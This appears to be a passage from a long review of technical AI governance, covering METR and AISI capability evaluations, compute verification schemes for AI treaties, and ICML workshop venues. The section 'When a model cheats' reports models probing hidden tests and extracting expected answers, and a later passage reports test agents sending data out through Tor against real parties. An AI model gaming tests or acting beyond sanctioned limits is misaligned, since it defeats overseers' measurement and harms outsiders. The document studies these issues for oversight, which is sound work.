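Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

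If a model's 50 per cent horizon is two hours, its 80 per cent horizon might be 24 minutes, since the 80 per cent horizon is usually four to six times shorter in METR's results. With natural logarithms, β is then about 0.86, and the curve gives the model a 23 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

The method comes from Item Response Theory, which examiners use to place questions and candidates on one scale, inferring how hard a question is from who gets it right. METR instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, so the result is in a unit that an official can understand without knowing the test. The horizon of leading models doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

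METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for two hours.

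METR's task times also reflect how long a newcomer would take. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that METR rates at two hours might take an experienced employee less than half an hour.

Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR leaves out the failures when it sets a task's length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the length up to which a model is more reliable than the people were. On that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's definition over the same period. METR has put little weight on the human success rates because it gave participants poor incentives to finish long tasks. That is a good reason not to forecast from those rates, but people who give up early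 also bias the timings, since only the faster or more persistent ones contribute to the average.

### Bringing out the best performance

Researchers often use benchmarks to compare models under the same conditions. A government that wants to know what an attacker could do with a model needs a measurement closer to the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Evaluators call the attempt to reach that limit elicitation, and much of AISI's recent research concerns how much computation it takes.

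*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, giving them 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working memory filled up, software replaced the older material with a summary. The models could also revise and resubmit their answers.

The effect depended heavily on the subject. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points, although there were only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The average gain was 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, and 0.3 points on a test of medical conversations.

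In half of the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic for cyber tests, since a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for someone who asks a hard question because they don't know the answer.

McFadyen and colleagues also calculated whether a model was still improving when the test stopped:

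g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

If a score rises from 60 to 61 per cent when the token budget doubles, g is about 3.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 as a plateau. For all ten models they examined on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which a hacker must find a hidden string, g was still above 1 at 50 million tokens, so the models' scores are lower bounds.

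A cap on tokens per task cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. The cap can therefore change how fast AI seems to be advancing. For models from the previous year, the trend in AISI's cyber time horizon was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 with the larger budget.

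The 14-hour figure needs caution because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI had kept the lower budget partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon, and partly to make results comparable over time. Using the same budget for comparability conflicts with elicitation, because it holds back new models more than old ones.

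### When a model cheats

METR found in June 2026 that scoring could change a result more than twentyfold, even though it looks like the simplest step because software can check whether a program runs or a hidden string is correct. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with its standard software. In one task, the model slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

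| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR's standard rule counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, so it measures whether the model does the work within the limits set for it. This may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. Counting these runs as successes may overestimate ability, since finding an answer in a hidden file doesn't show that a model could do weeks of programming. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

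Neither machine learning nor public policy had a settled rule for how to treat a model's cheating on a test. A benchmark's designer would normally fix the faulty task and run the test again. An official may care about the cheating itself, because a model that breaks a test's rules could do the same in use. METR said that none of its three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of the level OpenAI calls "Critical" for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

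Every model AISI checked in its cyber tests also sometimes attempted to cheat, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI used another language model to search the records, so its rates are probably too low. Asking the models didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

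AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated one. Reading transcripts can also reveal scores that are too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records and found refusals and faults in the models' use of tools, which a pass rate would have counted as ordinary failures.

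### Ten runs on a simulated company network

AISI's tests on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones illustrate how much can be concluded from a small number of runs. The network is a cyber range, a practice environment for attacks, with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model later finished in 6 of 10.

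Statisticians have several ways to put error bars on such a proportion. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With n = 10, the interval is about 11 to 60 per cent for p = 0.3 and about 31 to 83 per cent for p = 0.6.

The intervals overlap widely, though overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are the same. More directly, if the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, the two versions would differ by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. To distinguish true success rates of 30 and 60 per cent with reasonable confidence, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version, at up to 100 million tokens a run.

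AISI had other reasons to call the newer version stronger, including its 3 successes in 10 attempts at a second range that no model had finished before. But the 3 and 6 successes on the first range aren't enough for a regulator to conclude that the model had improved, let alone that its success rate had doubled.

One genuine success is enough for a regulator to conclude that the model can complete this attack. AISI says Mythos Preview, once given network access, can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems without human help. That already helps officials decide whether to warn businesses or restrict access to a model.

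The result does not measure how likely an attack on a real company is to succeed. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The Wilson interval also covers only the variation between runs on this one network, so more runs would narrow it but would not show how the model performs on other networks. Similarly, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that an AISI report on its tests is not an assessment of real-world risks today.

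Evaluators must be even more careful when interpreting failures. If a model failed ten times out of ten, the Wilson interval for its success rate would still extend to 28 per cent. To rule out a success rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, evaluators would need 299 failures in a row, by the formula Shavit used to calculate the number of chip inspections. At 100 million tokens each, those runs would use nearly 30 billion tokens. A lower token limit could hide what a model can do. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 10 million, even a model capable of the task would have failed every time. The European Commission's AI Office will face the same problem when providers of models above the compute threshold send it evaluations that found nothing dangerous.

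Readers used to error bars can misread AISI's charts of this range. The shaded band around each model's average runs from its worst attempt to its best, so adding runs can only widen the band or leave it unchanged, whereas a confidence interval generally narrows.

### Spending runs where they matter

Since repeating evaluations is expensive, evaluators need to know when to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch treats an evaluation as a sequence of measurements. His program, optstop, keeps testing until the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which AISI had also proposed for evaluations in 2025, to pool information across related tasks while allowing them to differ in difficulty.

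Educational testing has a similar technique, computerised adaptive testing, which uses a candidate's earlier answers to choose the next question. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to its testing software, links to it directly. But adaptive tests normally draw on a bank of questions whose difficulty is already known, and evaluators seldom have one for a new danger. Pilditch's program works without one. It also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent because, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out, finding a single rare success can be the whole purpose of a safety test.

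In its trials, the program saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned runs, and the conclusions were much the same. Those trials used public benchmarks and a generous plan of 200 questions with ten repetitions each. The program would save far fewer runs on a cyber range where only ten long runs are planned.

An estimate need not be precise if every value in its range would lead to the same decision. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, a nearly fivefold range. It still judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors in relation to two specific dangers, the automation of AI research and models that copy themselves outside human control. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range was too wide to base a decision on, so METR had to use other evidence.

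### Ordinary machine learning under another name?

Sceptics could say that all this is machine learning research with a policy label. Benchmarks have been central to machine learning for decades, and its conferences accept the new work. Kwa and colleagues published the time-horizon paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, and the website of ICML, another large machine learning conference, lists *Knowing When to Stop*. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment on existing benchmarks, and their results are as useful to a company choosing a coding assistant as to a government. The cyber tasks also have an older source in capture-the-flag exercises, which security trainers widely use, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

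This view explains the techniques well, but not everything evaluators have to do. Someone who introduces a benchmark can report that today's models score 5 per cent and leave the rest to future work. An evaluator who tells a government that a model can't carry out an attack has to show that a better prompt or a larger budget wouldn't have changed the result. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, and several people review any run that software or staff have flagged for possible cheating. Machine learning researchers could adopt these standards too, and McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators in general to report scores across a range of budgets.

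Containment is further from a benchmark designer's usual work, and a peer reviewer of an ordinary coding benchmark would rarely ask what happens if the model attacks someone outside the experiment. AISI gives models internet access in some cyber tests and turns off the developers' protective filters to find out what a capable attacker could achieve. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later described changes to its test environment.

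Evaluators also have to explain how far the developer controlled what they could publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Financial auditors would recognise this concern about independence more readily than most machine learning researchers would.

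These obligations arise because other people use the results, and a machine learning researcher could learn them on the job without joining a new field. The time horizon is better evidence of a distinct research community. METR designed it so that people outside machine learning could interpret the results, AISI adapted it to another subject, and a critic has used the same data to propose a different definition. But it has spread among people who test models, and engineers who design chip monitors have little use for it. That fits a separate specialism in evaluation, or a branch of machine learning with stricter duties, better than one creole that also includes the hardware work.

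## Verification: checking claims and agreements about AI

A developer that publishes a test result is making a claim about one model. To check it, an outsider needs to know that the developer tested the same model it sells and that the recorded answers came from that model. Two states that agree not to train models above a certain size have a harder task. Each has to check what the other declares and find out whether the other is training a model somewhere it hasn't declared.

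*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four goals. A verifier should confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared computations, and that they have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable score on a safety test. It should also confirm that declared work accounts for all use of known data centres, and that nobody has a large hidden one. Checking a company's claim about a model mostly involves the goals that concern declared work. An agreement between states requires all four, and a state that wants to cheat will probably exploit whichever one the verifier checks least well.

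### Borrowing from arms control

Baker and colleagues adapted these goals from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States declare their material and facilities. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has interfered between visits. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses each of the agency's tools as a possible model for AI.

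Chips suit this approach fairly well. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that the more of its computing power a state can account for, the less it has left for secret work. Nuclear inspectors reason about uranium in much the same way. The reasoning fails if the state also makes chips in secret.

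It also fails for software, because a state that promises to delete a model can keep a copy on a hidden disk. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that data has not been copied, so they concentrate on the chips. Because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, they also concentrate on what the chips compute.

Inspectors may also learn too much. Arms control already had this problem, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because inspectors would have needed access to the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets. AI makes the problem worse, since an inspector who copies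 a model's weights has taken the model. Most technical proposals therefore try to let a verifier check a computation without seeing it.

### Checking by recomputation

The simplest check is to repeat the work, as Shavit's inspectors would do with short stretches of training. When the owner of the chips (the "prover", a term from computer security) runs a job, it records the input, the output and the conditions. It then gives the verifier a hash of the record, which commits the prover to the record without revealing it.

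Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover sends the corresponding records to a computer that both sides trust. This computer checks each record against its hash, repeats the computation and compares the results. The verifier learns only whether they match.

Suppose that a fraction f of the records are false. By the reasoning that Shavit applied to chip inspections, the chance that n independent random checks find at least one of them is

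P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion records as on 100,000.

Rarer cheating takes more checks to find. If one record in 1,000 is false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding a false record, and the verifier needs 2,995 checks for a 95 per cent chance. The method can catch a state that cheats routinely, but it would almost certainly miss a single forbidden answer among a million permitted ones.

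These checks assume that the prover recorded everything. The verifier samples only from the records, so a prover that logs nine tenths of its work honestly and hides the rest will pass every check. The prover must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose.

The comparison must also be reliable. If recomputation exposes only half of the false records it examines, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If one in 100 honest records fails to match, the 300 checks will produce about three false alarms, and an AI developer that cheats could plausibly claim that its false records are false alarms too, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers from the same input.

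### Making the numbers match exactly

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. An AI chip splits long sums among many small units, so the order in which it combines the pieces affects the last digits.

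Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this apparent randomness isn't random. The order of additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together), and it stays the same if they do. He found one exception, a kind of addition in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In his tests, only certain software for models with heavily compressed weights did this.

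He therefore proposes that the prover record the chip type, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Most of these rarely change. The batch size changes more often, but recording it takes only one whole number per step. The contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the results in his experiments, so a verifier who wants to repeat one user's request may not need to see anyone else's.

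Cankaya first ran the same inputs repeatedly under fixed conditions. In one test, he did ten runs on each of seven NVIDIA products, and every product reproduced its own results to the last bit. The H100 and the newer H200 also matched each other, while the older A100 differed from both.

A verifier may not own the same chips as the prover, or may not trust them. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. He tested it mostly on parts of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In one test it predicted 71 million intermediate numbers without error. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model on an A100, though only for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. On an H100 with a 100-token input, it got 37.9 per cent of the numbers in one step wrong because NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary routine that the program did not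 cover.

When Cankaya repeated A100 runs on an H100 without the emulator, he could detect a change in the method the software used for one major part of the calculation, but not a change in batch size. A verifier with neither the prover's type of chip nor an emulator could therefore miss secret requests that the prover processed alongside the declared ones.

He estimates that the checks would need tens to hundreds of server processors. His appendix gives a wider range. Checking 3,200 records of average length a day would take about 30 processors, while checking 32,000 very long ones would take nearly 3,000. Both figures include a tenfold allowance for the extra work of emulation. Even the higher figure is small compared with a cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

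The main gap is that Cankaya tested the method only on inference. A treaty that limits training would need the method to work for training too, which nobody has yet demonstrated. Training software uses order-dependent addition more often than inference software does, although developers have alternatives and some already prefer them. Cankaya's emulator also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and, he says, include most leading models.

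Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, instead use statistical tests that tolerate harmless differences. They accept that exact comparison is simple when everyone uses one fixed setup, but expect real providers to use varied chips and software. That is a good argument for a customer who wants to compare several cloud services. It is weaker for a treaty, because a treaty could require each data centre to record its setup, and any tolerance gives a determined cheat room to hide information.

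### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Recomputation requires the prover to send its secrets to a computer that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The usual illustration of a zero-knowledge proof involves a colour-blind inspector and two balls that someone claims are different colours. The inspector hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the other person could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

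The developer of an AI model would first publish a commitment to its weights, then prove mathematically that a model with those weights gives a certain output for a certain input. An auditor could use this proof to confirm that a test score came from the model on sale, without holding the weights. Cankaya cites *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Sun, Li and Zhang, as an example for language models, and reports significant progress on speed. He adds that these proofs also need calculations that give the same result every time.

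A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that its declared model gave a particular answer while keeping the model secret, but it would not show whether the developer was also running undeclared models.

### Watching every wire

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses completeness. It proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to hash everything that goes in or out. The verifier would keep the hashes and could later demand the data behind any of them. The data centre's owner would send this data to a secure facility, where computers would check whether the declared work accounts for it.

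A cheater could try to hide results in permitted network traffic, either in message fields that can hold almost any number or in the timing of the messages. To prevent this, the device would overwrite those fields and release messages on a fixed schedule.

Some of the replacement numbers have to be random for security reasons, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message, so the two sides would generate each of these random numbers together. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random, because neither could adjust its number after seeing the other's.

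Rival states are also unlikely to trust the same processor. The design therefore uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that both sides can monitor the same signal without trusting a chip the other supplied. The owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the device follows the rules.

The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheat could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

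200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

This would be enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes the worst case, in which the cluster is fully busy and the cheater controls all its output. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. Exact recomputation would prevent most of the larger leak, so the fingerprinting scheme depends heavily on the kind of result Cankaya obtained for inference.

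Nobody has built the device. The team's simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Commercial equipment already does similar work much faster than the simulation. The scheme also assumes that information can leave only through the cables. Radio signals, power lines and heat can also carry information, and an employee could presumably carry out a disk. Preventing such leaks would take guards and inspections, which the design doesn't include.

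### Rules on research

Limits on chips may not stay effective for long if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) therefore asks how states could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. He works from a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be made safe. He doesn't say which research to ban.

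Scher lists 28 mechanisms: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that declare themselves, five for checking declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. He admits that five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense.

Many proposed verification methods have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states request inspections of any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, though no state has yet done so. Scher, however, compares chips that run only approved models to the copy protection on films and music, which he says has a poor record.

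Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and larger tests are easier to detect, so a secret laboratory might still need a monitored data centre to finish its work. Inspectors could review the code of training runs there for undeclared methods.

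Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for detecting secret projects. A whistleblower programme could start without new engineering, and the American financial regulator's programme has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But whistleblowers become less useful if AI systems take over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but very few people. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. This risk is higher than with chip monitoring because some of the mechanisms track what individual researchers write and do at work.

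### How ready the system is

Harack and colleagues combine these pieces into one system. Each state's data centres would produce commitments to their data and code, using either security features already on some AI chips or separate network hardware. The states would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, which would run the checks without showing the data to anyone. Harack and colleagues then judge which agreements states could verify.

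| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

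The change from "no" to "yes" for data centres is the most important estimate in the table, and it is an expert judgement that is not based on a pilot project. Harack and colleagues reached it even while assuming that developers could train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that states would use AI for their most sensitive work. They also think that engineers could design, build and install separate monitoring hardware in as little as several months of focused work. But they say elsewhere that many questions about the cost and difficulty of using network hardware at scale are unanswered. The five years also count only from the start of a serious effort.

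Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, from security features on chips to interviews with staff. They think each layer could eventually be enough to verify compliance, but expect that a state could get around the technical ones for now. They also limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes the small experiments that worry Scher.

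### No treaty to verify

No treaty in force limits the training of AI models, so critics can reasonably ask what this work on verification is for. The designs depend on political choices that nobody has made. States would have to decide how certain they need to be, what they would give up for more certainty, and where to put the neutral data centre. Engineers who guess at the answers may build a system for an agreement that no state wants. Scher, for example, is trying to find ways to verify compliance with a treaty that his own employer, MIRI, drafted.

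The usual reply is that the tools take years to build, while demand for them could arise suddenly. Baker and colleagues give the Cuban missile crisis as an example of a shock that led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Adding new features to chips would take several years, and Harack and colleagues think work on even the other hardware would have to begin at least a year before full-scale checks. States may also refuse to negotiate until they know checking is possible. They did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification.

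History doesn't entirely support the reply, since states signed the Biological Weapons Convention without a way to verify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also argues that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If so, states that badly wanted an agreement could begin with human inspectors and add devices later. Early research would then matter mainly because better tools would make inspections less intrusive, and so easier for a suspicious government to accept.

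Some of the tools would be useful even without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could apply the same methods to companies at home, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some blanket export bans. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents the technology as a way for the two countries to slow down together without trusting each other. Much of it could also help a regulator deal with a single distrustful company.

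### Does verification have methods of its own?

Most of the components are old. Hashes, random sampling and zero-knowledge proofs come from statistics and cryptography, and in the 1980s computer security researchers proposed devices that remove hidden messages from network traffic. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service similar to the re-run-and-compare check. The service settles disputes about AI outputs by having others repeat the computation and compare every bit, and it is meant for markets in which participants who cheat can lose money. AI developers also want reproducible calculations for purposes such as finding faults in training.

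The combination of conditions is more original. As in chip monitoring, the owner is the suspect, but the verifier has to check a computation, while arms inspectors usually count objects, and neither side will trust the other's chips. No parent field had much reason to work on all of these conditions together. One answer, at least on paper, is a device that reports to two rivals without requiring either to trust a processor the other supplied.

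The fingerprinting paper is also the clearest example so far of researchers working from a published list of problems. Cankaya and colleagues name two of Baker and colleagues' four goals as their main focus and design a device to meet them. The two papers have no authors in common. This is much stronger evidence of a shared agenda than the passing citations in the work on workload classification.

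It is less clear whether other teams have reused the methods. The fingerprinting paper takes its estimate of hidden information from work by Rinberg and colleagues, but Rinberg had already written *DiFR* with Luke Marks, who also co-wrote the fingerprinting paper. According to MIRI, Cankaya's paper on exact inference won the best paper award at the workshop where he presented it, which shows that peers valued it but not that anyone else has used it. Evaluation has a better record of reuse, since AISI has already applied METR's time horizon to another subject. Verification has the strongest claim to its own problem and a promising but weaker claim to its own methods.

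If this work becomes a field, it may not be called technical AI governance. Cankaya and colleagues write that "the field of AI Verification" has recently emerged, and Amodo dates "the verification field" to a 2020 paper, evidently the report by Brundage and colleagues.

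## Workshops, journals and peer review

Cankaya and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop on technical AI governance, though they may think of verification as its own field. The workshop was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul on 10 July 2026, a year after the first one in Vancouver. These two one-day meetings are the closest thing technical AI governance has to a regular venue.

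ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) lists eight organisers, including Reuel and Bucknall, and 27 papers (five talks and 22 posters). The organisers wrote in their abstract on ICML's website that the field "currently lacks sufficient venues for exchanging scholarly work". According to the abstract for ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, the field still "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue". The organisers wrote that as part of a proposal to ICML, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

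The 2025 workshop gave authors criticism and an audience, but no formal publication. The papers were non-archival, so authors could still submit the same work to a journal. Some cite their workshop papers as if there were proceedings. Scher's suggested citation for his 2026 paper, for example, lists the workshop as the book it appeared in and adds a public preprint number. Anyone who counts publications in this area has to check whether a preprint, a workshop paper and a later article are the same work.

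The audience was unusual for a machine learning conference. Before the Vancouver meeting, Lisa Soder of the think tank interface, who has helped to organise both workshops, named four government bodies that would take part: the British and Canadian institutes, the EU AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*). The event page for the evening social (TAIG @ ICML, *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025*, 2025) lists 225 guests, but the social was also open to people who had missed the workshop.

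### A slot to win every year

ICML doesn't guarantee a workshop a place in the next year's programme. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) report that they accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals, or just under 18 per cent. ICML had received about 150 proposals the year before. The conference accepted a higher share of papers, 26.6 per cent of the 24,661 it received, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

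The two chairs selected the workshops without outside reviewers. They ruled out topics that were irrelevant to ICML's audience, cut the list to about 70, and then compared proposals on similar subjects. They decided case by case whether to readmit a group that had run a workshop before or let a new group run one on the same topic. They wanted a wide range of subjects, which may have helped a fairly rare one like governance.

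Machine learning researchers therefore decide each year whether this meeting takes place. ICML (2026) set a 13 February deadline for workshop proposals and announced its decisions on 20 March, so someone starting a paper in January couldn't know whether the workshop would take place in July.

The same uncertainty applies to other specialisms. ICML's 2026 programme includes a third workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The previous one, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people. A workshop on deep learning for computer code has reached its fifth edition by moving between conferences. Both subjects are well-established branches of machine learning, so technical AI governance could have a long series of successful workshops and still be absorbed into machine learning.

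### Technical and policy reviewers

The organisers of the 2025 workshop promised that both technical and policy specialists would review every submission. One of the five talks that year was on the chip mechanisms that O'Gara and colleagues describe. In reviewing a paper on these mechanisms, a hardware engineer could judge whether an enclosure would resist tampering, and a policy specialist could judge whether a government could use it. As in a trading zone, both could recommend the paper without following each other's reasoning.

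If technical AI governance were a field of its own, an editor could send the paper to a reviewer trained in it, who could judge the enclosure and its use together. The 2025 rule suggests the organisers didn't expect to find enough such reviewers, or didn't want to rely on them.

The rule isn't conclusive, though. Medical journals often ask a statistician to check a clinical trial that a doctor also reviews, and that doesn't make medicine a temporary exchange between doctors and statisticians. Someone also has to decide when the two reviewers disagree. In 2025 that was presumably the organisers' job, and several of them had helped to write the list of open problems. If they could weigh a technical objection against a political one, the workshop already had a few people with both kinds of expertise, even if each reviewer had only one.

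The organisers' abstract for 2026 doesn't repeat the promise. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) thanks the workshop's anonymous reviewers for their suggestions, so anonymous review continued, but the paper doesn't show whether the reviewers came from both machine learning and policy. If the organisers dropped the promise because enough reviewers could now judge a whole paper, that would be evidence for a creole, but if they dropped it because policy specialists were hard to recruit and machine learning researchers did the reviewing, that would point to absorption.

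### Who came back

The 27 papers in the 2025 programme have 163 different authors, 34 of whom are listed on a single paper. At least three of the 163, Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and Robi Rahman, were authors again in 2026. Others appeared in different roles or at different meetings.

| Person | ICML workshop, 2025 | Events in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Barnett | Author | Author at the second workshop |
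| Aaron Scher | Author | Author at the second workshop |
| Robi Rahman | Author | Author of two papers at the second workshop |
| Kevin Wei | Author | Organiser of the second workshop |
| Lisa Soder | Organiser | Organiser of the second workshop |
| Anka Reuel | Organiser | Speaker at a policy conference in Washington |
| Ben Bucknall | Organiser | Speaker at the Washington conference |
| Stephen Casper | Author | Speaker at the Washington conference |
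| Patricia Paskov | Author | Speaker at the Washington conference |
| Yani Ioannou | Author | Organiser of an ICML workshop on neural networks |

Wei's move from author to organiser is a good sign for the workshop's survival. But the three returning authors are connected through MIRI, which lists all their 2026 papers among the six from its technical governance team. They may have come back because their team works on these subjects and sends its papers to this workshop. If so, their return is little evidence that other authors will come back.

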